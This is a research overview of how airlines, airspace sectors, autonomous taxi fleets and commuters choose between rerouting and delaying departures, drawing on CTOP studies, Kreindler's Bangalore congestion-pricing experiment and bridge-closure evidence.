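Combining a detour with a delay makes sense only if the detour also has a queue. Kim and Hansen (2013), in *A framework for the assessment of collaborative en route resource allocation strategies*, cite work by Yoon and colleagues on a single flight with uncertainty about when the weather will clear. A flight that will take the detour should leave on time, because waiting on the ground is useful only if the flight will use its original route.

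### Why flights take the detour too late

Estes and Ball's main criticism is that the program can cause far more delay than necessary, even when the FAA sets the right number of slots. Suppose R flights a minute are due to enter an area that can take only a fraction a of them. If nobody takes a detour, the k-th flight has a delay of

(1 − a)k/(aR) minutes.

With one flight due every two minutes and half the usual capacity, each flight waits 2 minutes longer than the one before. If every flight has a detour that is as bad as a 20-minute wait, no flight takes it until the delay reaches 20 minutes, at the tenth flight. After that, half the flights take the detour and half wait 20 minutes, so each of them loses the equivalent of 20 minutes.

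Over two hours, 60 flights would have a total cost of about 1,100. If every second flight took the detour from the start, the total would be 600, because the area could handle the rest without delay. The flights on the detour would be no worse off than most flights under the current rule.

The program starts rerouting flights too late because it compares the costs of one flight at a time, without counting the delay each flight causes for those behind it. Drivers with fixed departure times started using the detour too late for the same reason. Estes and Ball note that early rerouting requires confidence that the restriction will last. If the storm cleared after 15 minutes, the first detours would have cost more than the delays they prevented.

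### Why an airline might hide a detour

An airline can also lose by telling the FAA about a detour. Suppose it has one flight due to enter the area at 10:00 and another at 10:30, and slots are five minutes apart. On the direct route, the earlier flight would get the 10:30 slot, a 30-minute delay, and the later one the 11:10 slot, a 40-minute delay. The earlier flight could instead take a detour that the airline considers equivalent to a 20-minute delay.

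If the airline lists the detour, the program reroutes the earlier flight and moves every flight behind it up by one slot. The later flight still waits 35 minutes, so the two flights cost the airline 55 in total. If the airline hides the detour, the program gives the earlier flight the 10:30 slot. Airlines may swap slots between their own flights, so the airline gives this slot to the later flight, which then has no delay. It sends the earlier flight on the detour, and the two flights cost it 20 in total.

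Estes and Ball propose solving this problem with a method the FAA already uses when airlines cancel flights. The airline that gives up a slot gets the first chance to fill it with another of its own flights. The slot goes to another airline only if none of those flights can use it. In the example, the later flight would get the 10:30 slot even if the airline listed the detour, so the airline would gain nothing by hiding it.

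To reduce the excess delay, they would also compare the airline's total cost with and without the detour, rather than the cost of one flight. Suppose the earlier flight would wait only 15 minutes for the 10:30 slot. The current program would keep it on the direct route, because waiting costs 15 and the detour costs 20. The revised program would send it on the detour, because this would cost the flight 5 more but save the later flight 40. The airline would then account for the delays its flights cause each other, but not those they cause other airlines.

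### How much the changes would save

Estes and Ball tested their proposals on the flights that crossed a busy area west of Washington, New York and Boston during four hours on 6 September 2016. They had little data on the cost of detours, so they drew these costs at random and repeated the test 100 times. Most of the costs were equivalent to well under an hour of ground delay. The table gives the average cost per flight in minutes of ground delay, before and after airlines swap slots and reroute flights themselves. In the last two columns, airlines hide a detour whenever they would rather keep the slot.

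| Method | All detours listed, before | After | Some detours hidden, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current program | 27.4 | 23.4 | 44.1 | 22.5 |
| Own flights get first chance at a slot | 25.8 | 22.8 | 25.8 | 22.8 |
| The same, and compare the airline's total cost | 21.0 | 20.4 | 21.2 | 19.8 |

The lowest possible average was 15.4, but reaching it would require every airline to report its costs truthfully even when it would gain by lying.

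Hiding detours initially raised the average assigned delay from 27.4 to 44.1 minutes. The airlines then rerouted many of the flights themselves, and the final average was slightly lower than with full disclosure. The disadvantage is that traffic managers learn less from the FAA's first schedule about where flights will go.

Estes and Ball also calculated what happens if no airline lists a detour. The average delay is then 186 minutes, but it drops to 25.1 minutes once airlines swap slots and reroute flights. This process resembles an Airspace Flow Program, and its final cost is only 7 per cent higher than with the current version of CTOP. If real detours cost about as much as the random ones, airlines gain little from listing them unless the FAA also changes how it assigns routes.

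Other work suggests airlines would still have reasons to be strategic. Clarke, Kim and Cruciol (2015), in *Analysis of Gaming Issues in Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)*, simulated 331 flights from six US cities to the New York area. An airline that varied the number of routes it listed to suit the situation did at least as well as it would have by listing any fixed number, and up to 14 per cent better. They found that equilibria can exist but are often fragile, because an airline can raise its rivals' costs while adding little to its own.

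Kim and Hansen's 2015 study examines when airlines would submit their lists of preferred routes and slots if the first to submit had first choice. Submitting early secures a better choice, but waiting lets an airline learn more about the weather and its own operations. In many of the study's examples, airlines do best by submitting at the start. In a numerical example from Kim and Hansen's 2013 study, serving airlines in the order in which they submitted complete preferences could cost less than a central plan based on partial information.

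### What happens when only some airlines list routes

Airlines considering investing in CTOP wanted to know whether they would gain if their competitors did not take part. Hodell, Brasil and colleagues studied this question at a 2018 NASA workshop with representatives of the FAA and three airlines (*Demonstrating Early-Adopter Benefits of Submitting Multiple Trajectory Options for Airlines*). They simulated 185 flights to New York's LaGuardia airport on a stormy day. The airport could take 36 flights an hour, slightly fewer than were due, and the storm limited the western approach to four an hour. Flights from the west could instead use the northern or southern approach, which added about 15 minutes or less to their flying time.

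The table gives the total ground delay in hours. Delta operated 56 per cent of the flights in the program.

| Who lists routes | Delta | American | Southwest | United | JetBlue | All flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 48.3 | 33.6 | 21.1 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 118.5 |
| Delta only | 17.1 | 16.9 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 52.9 |
| The other four | 34.4 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 48.5 |
| Everybody | 23.7 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 44.6 |

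Delta gained by listing its routes whether or not American, Southwest and United listed theirs, and those three gained by listing theirs whatever Delta did. This remains true if an extra hour in the air counts as two hours on the ground. Airlines that listed nothing still benefited when others listed routes, because rerouted flights left room on the western approach. But each airline that could reroute had the shortest delays when some of its competitors listed nothing, since fewer flights then used the other approaches.

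JetBlue is the exception because all its flights already used the southern approach, where other airlines' detours added to the traffic. When every airline listed routes, the average delay fell from 179 minutes to 30 in the west but rose from 6 minutes to 25 in the south.

These results may not contradict Estes and Ball, who found that airlines can gain by hiding detours. Hiding a detour is profitable because the airline can keep a slot for one flight and reroute another. In the four NASA runs, an airline that listed nothing could not do this and just accepted its delays. Each run also covered only one traffic pattern, and the benefits depended on where each airline's flights came from.

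In a fifth run, the participants chose the detours by hand. Total ground delay was 44.0 hours, about the same as when the program chose from everybody's lists. But the participants rerouted 31 flights instead of 23, which added 6.8 hours of flying instead of 5. They could not see in advance how much room the other detours would leave on the western approach, so they sent more flights away from it than necessary.

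### Has CTOP caught on?

In 2019, Estes and Ball wrote that CTOP had seen only limited use. They suggested that its complexity burdened both the FAA and the airlines, and that its benefits in particular settings were unclear. *Mechanisms for Trajectory Options Allocation in Collaborative Air Traffic Flow Management* (Mohanavelu Umamagesh, 2018) adds that airlines were concerned about how the program assigns slots. According to Hodell and colleagues, most airlines had no procedure for producing lists of routes, and they had little reason to create one while traffic managers rarely used the program.

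These accounts do not show how much the FAA uses CTOP in 2026. *Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management* (Im, 2026) describes a research model of a decentralised version, in which several airspace managers propose routes and negotiate while an authority adjusts a kind of tax. In experiments, a higher tax made the outcome fairer and more efficient but required more rounds of negotiation. The overview does not cover whether the FAA's own program has become more common.

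### Sectors that delay flights in their own interest

In some airspace, the large operators in the game could be the sectors themselves, the blocks of airspace that separate teams of controllers manage. Im, Delahaye and colleagues (2025), in *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation*, model sectors that choose departure times for the flights under their control. Routes are fixed, so the model covers only delay. A sector is overloaded when it contains more aircraft than its capacity allows. Its overload L counts the excess aircraft and how long they are there, and each sector i tries to minimise

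L_i + κ × (sum of L_j over all other sectors j).

A sector with κ = 0 considers only its own overload, while one with κ = 1 gives every sector equal weight.

If κ is 1, all sectors minimise the same total, which serves as a potential function, so they reach an equilibrium by taking turns to improve their choices. With a smaller κ, a sector might relieve its own overload by causing one in a neighbouring sector. Im and colleagues prove that the process still ends if no sector may make a change that causes an overload at a place and time that had none before. Under this rule, the set of overloaded places and times never grows, so it can change only a finite number of times. While the set stays the same, the game has a potential function, so the sectors eventually run out of improvements to make.

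At the end, no sector can do better by making a change the rule allows, but some overload may remain. The rule also requires sectors to take turns and share information about traffic everywhere.

Im and colleagues tested this with a month of flights through 28 sectors around Brest, in north-western France. The first of these sectors on each flight's route controlled the flight and could delay it by up to 30 minutes, in five-minute steps. The table gives the average share of overload that each method removed.

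| Method | Up to 10 aircraft per sector | Up to 7 aircraft per sector |
|---|---|---|
| Purely selfish sectors (κ = 0) | 71% | 51% |
| Sectors with any of the positive values of κ | 99% | 80% |
| First come, first served | 98% | 78% |
| Central optimisation | 100% | 88% |

The smallest positive κ was one millionth, too small for any sector to accept more overload of its own to help another, so it only breaks ties. A sector often has many timetables that are equally good for itself, and even this slight concern for others leads it to choose one that also helps them.

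The sectors in this model give no weight to delay itself. With a positive κ, they delayed flights by about 14 minutes on average, compared with 3.7 minutes under first come, first served, which removed almost as much overload. A further optimisation step cut the average to 2.5 minutes without increasing any sector's overload, but the resulting timetable may not be an equilibrium. An airline that paid for those delays would care a great deal about the difference and might prefer a detour, which the model does not offer.

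### Self-driving fleets

A company that runs self-driving taxis could choose both the route and the departure time of every car. Coppola, Hiermann and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each choice would contribute to reducing congestion in *Integrated Balanced and Staggered Routing in Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems*. They simulated about 6,000 trips within an hour on the streets of southern Manhattan, using taxi records from 31 days. For each trip, the company could choose from up to five routes and delay the start by up to a fifth of the time the shortest route would take on empty streets, so a five-minute trip could start at most one minute late. No trip could start early.

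In the baseline, every car leaves at its preferred time and takes the route that looks fastest at that moment. Delay is all travel time beyond what the shortest route would take on empty streets, so it includes the time added by a detour.

| What the company controls | Typical reduction in total delay |
|---|---|
| Routes only | 12% |
| Departure times only | 13% |
| Both | 23% |

Rerouting and delaying departures each reduced congestion by about the same amount, and using both reduced it by almost the sum of the two. Better routes alone removed about 15 hours of congestion each day, but the detours added about six hours of driving. When the company also delayed departures, it removed up to 25 hours of congestion and added slightly less detour driving, because it could keep more cars on their shortest routes. Most of the delays were under 40 seconds.

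In the bottleneck model with identical drivers, by contrast, all the savings came from changes in departure times. That result assumes drivers have already adjusted both their routes and departure times. In the Manhattan baseline, drivers cannot change their departure times and do not anticipate how traffic will develop, so part of the gain from better routes comes from correcting their mistakes.

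The comparison also favours later departures because the company minimises only time on the road and ignores waiting before the trip, as long as the car arrives before a set limit. If passengers minded a minute of waiting as much as a minute in traffic, many of the later departures would lose their advantage. On the other hand, the tight limit rules out longer shifts that might save more time. The overall gains are modest. Congestion accounts for only about 12 per cent of travel time in the baseline, so cutting that delay by 23 per cent shortens the average trip by about 3 per cent. The company also knows every trip in advance, so Coppola and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what a real fleet could achieve.

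Studies of air taxis offer less evidence on this comparison. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (Wu, Weitz and colleagues, 2025) models operators who weigh the cost of a delay against the cost of a path, but reports only how much tolls reduce congestion overall.

### When the fleet shares the road

Coppola and colleagues also simulated a day on which the company controls only some of the cars. If the company tries to reduce everyone's travel time, the first cars it controls make the most difference. Controlling a tenth of the traffic achieves a quarter of the largest possible reduction in delay, and controlling half achieves three quarters.

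A company that considers only its own cars does less for traffic as a whole, and the benefits grow more evenly with the size of its fleet. Its own cars have short delays, while other drivers' delays remain relatively high. Other drivers still gain at every fleet size, because keeping the company's cars out of each other's way also keeps some of them out of other drivers' way.

In these simulations, the other drivers keep the routes and departure times they had before the company took control. Real drivers would probably notice that the usual route had become faster and return to it, or leave closer to their preferred time. They could then fill some of the road space the fleet had freed, and the company might want to change its plans again. So the simulations show what a fleet could gain before others respond, rather than an equilibrium between the fleet and other drivers.

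## What do people choose when both responses are open to them?

In the models, operators compare every route and departure time and pick the combination that is best for them. Real commuters have habits, know little about roads they don't use and may not bother to change anything to save a minute. Researchers have watched them choose in simulated traffic, charged them real money for their usual trips and surveyed them after bridges closed.

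### Commuters in simulated traffic

*Experimental investigation of route and departure time choice dynamics of urban commuters* (Mahmassani and Stephan, 1988) reports an experiment in which real commuters chose routes and departure times in a simulated road system for seven weeks. It was the last of three such experiments at the University of Texas at Austin, all described in *Dynamics of Urban Commuter Behavior Under Real-Time Traffic Information* (Chen and Mahmassani, 1999). The first two each had 100 participants and a single road, so people could change only their departure time. The third had 200 participants and two parallel roads.

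A computer model calculated the traffic resulting from everyone's choices, and participants could then adjust their plans for the next day. Some knew only how long their own trip had taken, while others also saw the previous day's arrival times for every departure time they could have chosen.

Participants sometimes kept their plans even when a better option existed. Their behaviour fitted what the researchers call an indifference band, a range of results that a commuter considers close enough to what they want. For example, someone who wants to arrive at 8:50 and accepts anything within ten minutes will keep leaving at 8:15 and arriving at 8:58, even if leaving at 8:05 would mean a shorter queue and an arrival closer to 8:50.

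Indifference bands may help explain why real traffic is steadier from day to day than most theoretical models predict.

In later simulations by the same group, live traffic information became less reliable as more drivers reacted to it. Once more than about a quarter of drivers had the information, travel times were hard to improve further without central coordination.

### Live information and changes of route

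Chen and Mahmassani then built a simulator in which many commuters could drive through the same traffic. Participants chose a departure time and a route at home, and could change route on the way. Their traffic information ranged from reliable predictions to random travel times.

When participants found the information unreliable, they tended to keep their usual departure time and change their route, both before leaving and during the trip. They were more likely to change route after the system had underestimated a travel time than after it had overestimated one. They also changed routes more often than commuters without live information did in earlier studies. This may be partly because a driver who has already left home can change only the route, but that doesn't explain the route changes made before departure, when both choices were still open.

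Even so, participants preferred to stay on their current road, and they followed the system's advice more often when it recommended that road. *Dynamics of commuting decision behaviour under advanced traveller information systems* (1999) reports a related experiment in which commuters changed route only if they expected to save more than a certain amount of time, which was at least about one minute.

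A threshold that low makes little difference to the test for taking a detour. In the earlier example with a 12-minute detour, a driver who insists on saving at least a minute would take the detour when leaving between minutes 26 and 54 instead of between 24 and 56. A driver with a threshold of 8 minutes would never take it, because the wait peaks at 20 minutes.

Some newer laboratory games offer only one of the two choices. In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007), groups of 18 people choose between a main road and a side road. *Commuting departure time choice under stochastic demand* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines departure times when the amount of traffic is uncertain. Such games can show how people learn about one choice, but not whether they would have preferred the other.

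### Charging commuters in Bangalore

Kreindler (2024), in *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, studied 497 commuters in Bangalore, India, on their actual trips by car, motorcycle or scooter. Unlike people in a simulation, they could really be late for work. Surveyors recruited them at petrol stations, and a phone app recorded where and when they drove. Participants who faced charges had them deducted from a prepaid account and received the remaining balance each week.

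Kreindler used two kinds of charge, never both at once for the same person.

| | Peak-hour charge | Route charge |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | trips that start near the peak | trips through a small area on the usual route |
| Amount | up to 12 or 24 rupees per kilometre | 80 or 160 rupees |
| Duration | three weeks | one week |
| How to avoid it | leave earlier or later | take a detour that is 3 to 14 minutes longer |

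The peak-hour charge rose from zero to its maximum over an hour, stayed there for an hour and fell back to zero over another hour, in the morning and again in the evening. The route charge applied to 254 participants, at most once in each half of the day. Half of them faced it in the first week of the experiment and the rest in the fourth, so those charged later served as a comparison group in the first week.

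With the peak-hour charge, commuters who travelled before the morning peak left 3 to 4 minutes earlier on average. The response after the peak could not be measured precisely. The charge had little effect on the number of trips, but participants also paid a fee on weekdays when they made no trips, which Kreindler imposed to stop them from leaving their phones at home. The experiment therefore could not measure how many trips the charge alone would have prevented. A separate group that received daily messages about their trips and how to shorten them, but no charges, did not measurably change their departure times.

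The route charge raised the share of trips that took a detour by 27 percentage points. In the first week, commuters who faced the charge avoided the area on about 40 per cent of their trips, compared with 12 per cent in the comparison group.

Some kept using the detour after the charge ended. Kreindler (2024), in *Supplement to "Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing"*, estimates that 9 of the 27 percentage points remained a week later. The effect also lasted among commuters who had used a detour before the experiment, so Kreindler attributes it mainly to the effort of changing routes rather than the discovery of a good road. That effort discourages people from switching back as well as from switching in the first place.

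### Four minutes against 27 percentage points

Each charge left participants with only one practical way to avoid it. Leaving a little later did not avoid the route charge, which applied from 7 am to 9 pm, and taking a detour did not avoid the peak-hour charge. The results therefore do not show that commuters find it easier to change route than departure time.

The rewards were also very different. On a typical trip of 6 kilometres, the higher peak-hour charge reached 144 rupees. It took an hour to rise to that level, so a commuter who usually left while it was rising saved 2.4 rupees for each minute they left earlier, or about 10 rupees for four minutes. Someone who usually left in the middle of the peak would have had to leave 90 minutes earlier to pay nothing.

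The average detour, by contrast, took only 6.5 extra minutes and saved at least 80 rupees, or about 12 rupees a minute, which is five times the reward for leaving earlier. Most trips still went through the charged area.

The two figures also measure different things. The first is an average change in minutes, which could come from many small shifts or a few large ones. The second is the share of trips that switched between two routes. To compare the responses, Kreindler had to estimate how much commuters mind each minute of driving, of being early and of being late.

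### What do the choices cost?

Ordinary travel records are not enough to estimate these costs. For the median commuter in the experiment, the time of the first trip to work had a standard deviation of 29 minutes. Someone whose departure time varies this much may be flexible, or may have to be at work at a different time each day. Kreindler proves, in a simplified model, that departure times alone cannot distinguish these cases but that responses to charges can. A commuter who responds to a charge at 9:00 by travelling at many different times is flexible, whereas one who moves only to 8:55 or 9:05 is not.

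Kreindler then fitted a model of the morning commute to the choices of 304 participants. The model allows for uncertain travel times and for each commuter's preferred arrival time to vary from day to day. The first row of the table gives the main estimates in rupees an hour, with α for travel, β for early arrival and γ for late arrival, as before. When Kreindler ran the experiment in 2017, 100 rupees were worth about $1.55.

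| Assumption | Travel (α) | Early arrival (β) | Late arrival (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 595 | 534 | 346 |
| Each commuter has a 50% chance of ignoring the charges | 29 | 244 | 1,340 |
| Changing route has no cost of its own | 2,200 | 647 | 499 |

In the main model, changing from the usual route costs a commuter 82 rupees, as much as eight minutes of driving. The average detour of 6.5 minutes costs another 64 rupees in travel time. Arriving about 7 minutes early or 11 minutes late instead would also cost 64 rupees, so each minute early is almost as burdensome as a minute of driving, and each minute late is less so.

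This contradicts the usual ratios, in which earliness costs half as much as travel and lateness twice as much, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 249 to 996 rupees for travel, from 197 to 1,426 for lateness and from 255 to 3,000 for earliness. The estimation capped values at 3,000, so the interval for earliness has no real upper limit. Kreindler cannot rule out the higher ratios that Small estimated for American commuters. It is also uncertain which of the two schedule costs is larger, partly because the experiment may have measured the cost of earliness among people who already travel early and the cost of lateness among those who travel late.

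Participants valued travel time at 3.6 times the average wage in the sample, compared with a usual range of half the wage to the full wage in rich countries. Part of the difference may be that participants overestimated the length of detours. They put the average detour at 13.6 minutes, about twice the time on Google Maps. If they based their choices on that figure, the value they placed on each perceived minute would be half as high.

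Assumptions about attention matter even more. In a phone survey, about half of those who faced charges did not remember features of their treatment. If half of them really ignored the charges, their choices would imply a very low value of travel time (second row of the table), and detours would cost far less than changes of departure time. If instead changing route had no cost of its own, the same choices would imply that detours cost much more. Kreindler rejects this last assumption because it cannot explain why people kept using detours after the charge ended.

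An earlier analysis of the experiment, the International Growth Centre's *Congestion pricing to solve peak-hour traffic jams?*, also reached a different result. It reports that a typical commuter would be willing to leave an hour earlier if the trip then took 15 minutes less. If that commuter would otherwise arrive on time, this means they mind a minute of arriving early about a fifth as much as a minute of travel, compared with nine tenths as much in the 2024 paper.

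A more robust conclusion is that, without a charge, a commuter crossing Bangalore who wants to arrive at 10:00 should not leave at 7:00 just to avoid traffic. The trip takes about an hour at 9:00 and 40 minutes at 7:00, so leaving at 7:00 would save 20 minutes of driving but mean arriving 140 minutes early. With the main estimates, the shorter drive is worth 198 rupees and arriving early costs 1,246. Even with the highest value of travel time and the lowest cost of earliness in the confidence intervals, the saving would be 332 rupees and the cost 595.

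### Why the gain is 5.7 per cent instead of 50

Kreindler also simulated the best possible charges for the whole morning peak, first with a single route for each commuter. The charges cut the average trip of 37.5 minutes by 2.4 minutes. The time saved was worth about 24 rupees, but commuters lost about two thirds of that by travelling at less convenient times, which left a net gain of 8.9 rupees per trip.

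Without charges, a trip costs 390 rupees in total, so the gain is 2.3 per cent. Of that total, 233 rupees are the cost of driving on empty roads, which no charge can reduce. The best charges save 5.7 per cent of the other 157 rupees (confidence interval 1.1 to 13.6 per cent). In the basic bottleneck model, the best toll saves 50 per cent of the equivalent cost, because queueing makes up half of that cost and the toll removes all the queueing.

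The difference comes mainly from how traffic slows down. At a bottleneck, drivers can leave home later, skip the queue and still arrive at the same time. Kreindler found no such opportunity in data from about 140,000 trips in Bangalore. The time needed to drive a kilometre there rises linearly with the number of vehicles on the road, from about 2 minutes at night to about 4 at the peak. Each vehicle slows the others a little at any level of traffic, and delays fall only if some people travel at a different time.

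Suppose each driver's delay, in seconds, equals the number of drivers in the same time slot. One slot has 100 drivers and the next has 90. A driver who moves to the second slot cuts their own delay from 100 seconds to 91. The 99 drivers left behind save a second each, but the 90 in the other slot lose a second each, so the others gain only 9 seconds in total. A self-interested driver moves if the inconvenience is worth less than 9 seconds of delay, and a planner would want the move if it is worth less than 18. A charge therefore helps only by persuading drivers whose inconvenience is worth between 9 and 18 seconds, and each move saves less than 9 seconds after subtracting that inconvenience.

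Commuters are reluctant to travel at very different times, which limits the gain further. They mostly move to nearby times, when the roads are almost as full. But if Bangalore's roads worked like a bottleneck, differences in preferred arrival times would not be enough to explain the small gain. In the earlier example with 6,000 drivers on a single road, spreading their preferred times over an hour would increase the share of the total cost that the best toll removes from half to two thirds.

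The table shows how the gain changes with the assumptions. All figures are percentages of total trip cost, so the main result appears as 2.3 instead of 5.7.

| Simulation | Gain from the best charges |
|---|---|
| Main version | 2.3% |
| Delay rises ever more slowly as traffic grows | 0.1% |
| Delay rises ever more steeply as traffic grows | 11.6% |
| Travel time costs a quarter as much | 1.0% |
| Early arrival costs a quarter as much | 3.6% |
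| Two routes, congestion rises 15% more steeply on one | 2.9% |
| Two routes, congestion rises 30% more steeply on one | 4.0% |

The benefits of charges depend most on how traffic affects travel times on the road. Kreindler therefore expects charges to bring larger benefits on motorways, which the bottleneck model describes better, than in cities with roads like Bangalore's.

In Kreindler's simulation of Bangalore, peak-hour charges leave people who travel at the peak worse off, even after a refund. They gain the most from faster roads but also pay the highest charges, over 25 rupees per kilometre. In the basic bottleneck model, by contrast, an equal refund leaves every driver better off.

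### Adding a second route

In the last two rows of the table, commuters can choose between two equally long routes as well as between departure times. An extra car causes more delay on one route than on the other. Without charges, that route is slightly slower during the peak and carries slightly less traffic. The best charges vary by route and time, and they make that route the faster of the two.

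Charges can apparently improve the choice of route as well as the choice of time, as on Pigou's two roads and unlike in the bottleneck model with identical drivers. But the simulation does not show how much of the extra gain comes from rerouting, because making one route steeper also raises the benefit of moving trips away from the peak, even if everyone keeps the same route. This version also leaves out the 82-rupee cost of changing route. The gain is still modest, at no more than 4 per cent of total trip cost.

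### When a bridge closes

When a bridge closes, its users must take another route if they still want to drive across, so the number who reroute does not show what they would have preferred. Changes in departure time are voluntary but harder to measure. If a car passes a survey point five minutes later than usual, its driver may have left later or been delayed by a queue. Batley and Clegg discuss this problem and review several closures in *Driver Route and Departure Time Choices*.

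The authorities in York, England, closed Lendal Bridge to most traffic for six months in 1978. In surveys, 15 per cent of drivers said they had changed the time of their journey by more than ten minutes. Yet even in the morning peak, journeys took only 2.8 minutes longer on average. Batley and Clegg suggest that these changes may have prevented worse congestion, or that drivers may have overreacted to the congestion they expected.

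The Tasman Bridge in Hobart, Australia, collapsed in 1975 after a ship hit it. The morning peak, which had lasted from 7:00 to 9:00 the year before, then began at 6:30. Queues can only delay drivers, so some people must have left home sooner, though the earlier peak does not show how many.

Some drivers rerouted voluntarily when the Kinnaird Bridge in Edmonton, Canada, closed. At least a quarter of the traffic on one road that did not lead to the bridge moved to another street, apparently to avoid drivers diverted from the bridge. Before the closure, 60 per cent of drivers travelled at the same time, to within five minutes, on two different days. This fell to 20 per cent when one of the two days was after the closure, but some of the change may be due to delay rather than a decision to leave at another time.

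A larger case is the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which carried about 140,000 vehicle trips a day until it collapsed in August 2007 (Zhu and Levinson, *Traffic Flow and Road User Impacts of the Collapse of the I-35W*, 2010). The Minnesota Department of Transportation's summary, *Responding to the Unexpected* (2010), reports that travellers most often changed their route and departure time, and less often cancelled trips or chose other destinations. Traffic settled into a new pattern within about six weeks.

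A replacement bridge opened in 2008 but carried less traffic than the old one, even though it would have saved many travellers a substantial amount of time. *Indifference bands for boundedly rational route switching* (2017) explains this with a model in which drivers change route only if the time saved exceeds a personal threshold, as in the laboratory experiments. The Minnesota summary suggests that some drivers had become used to their new routes and that others may have avoided the site because of the disaster.
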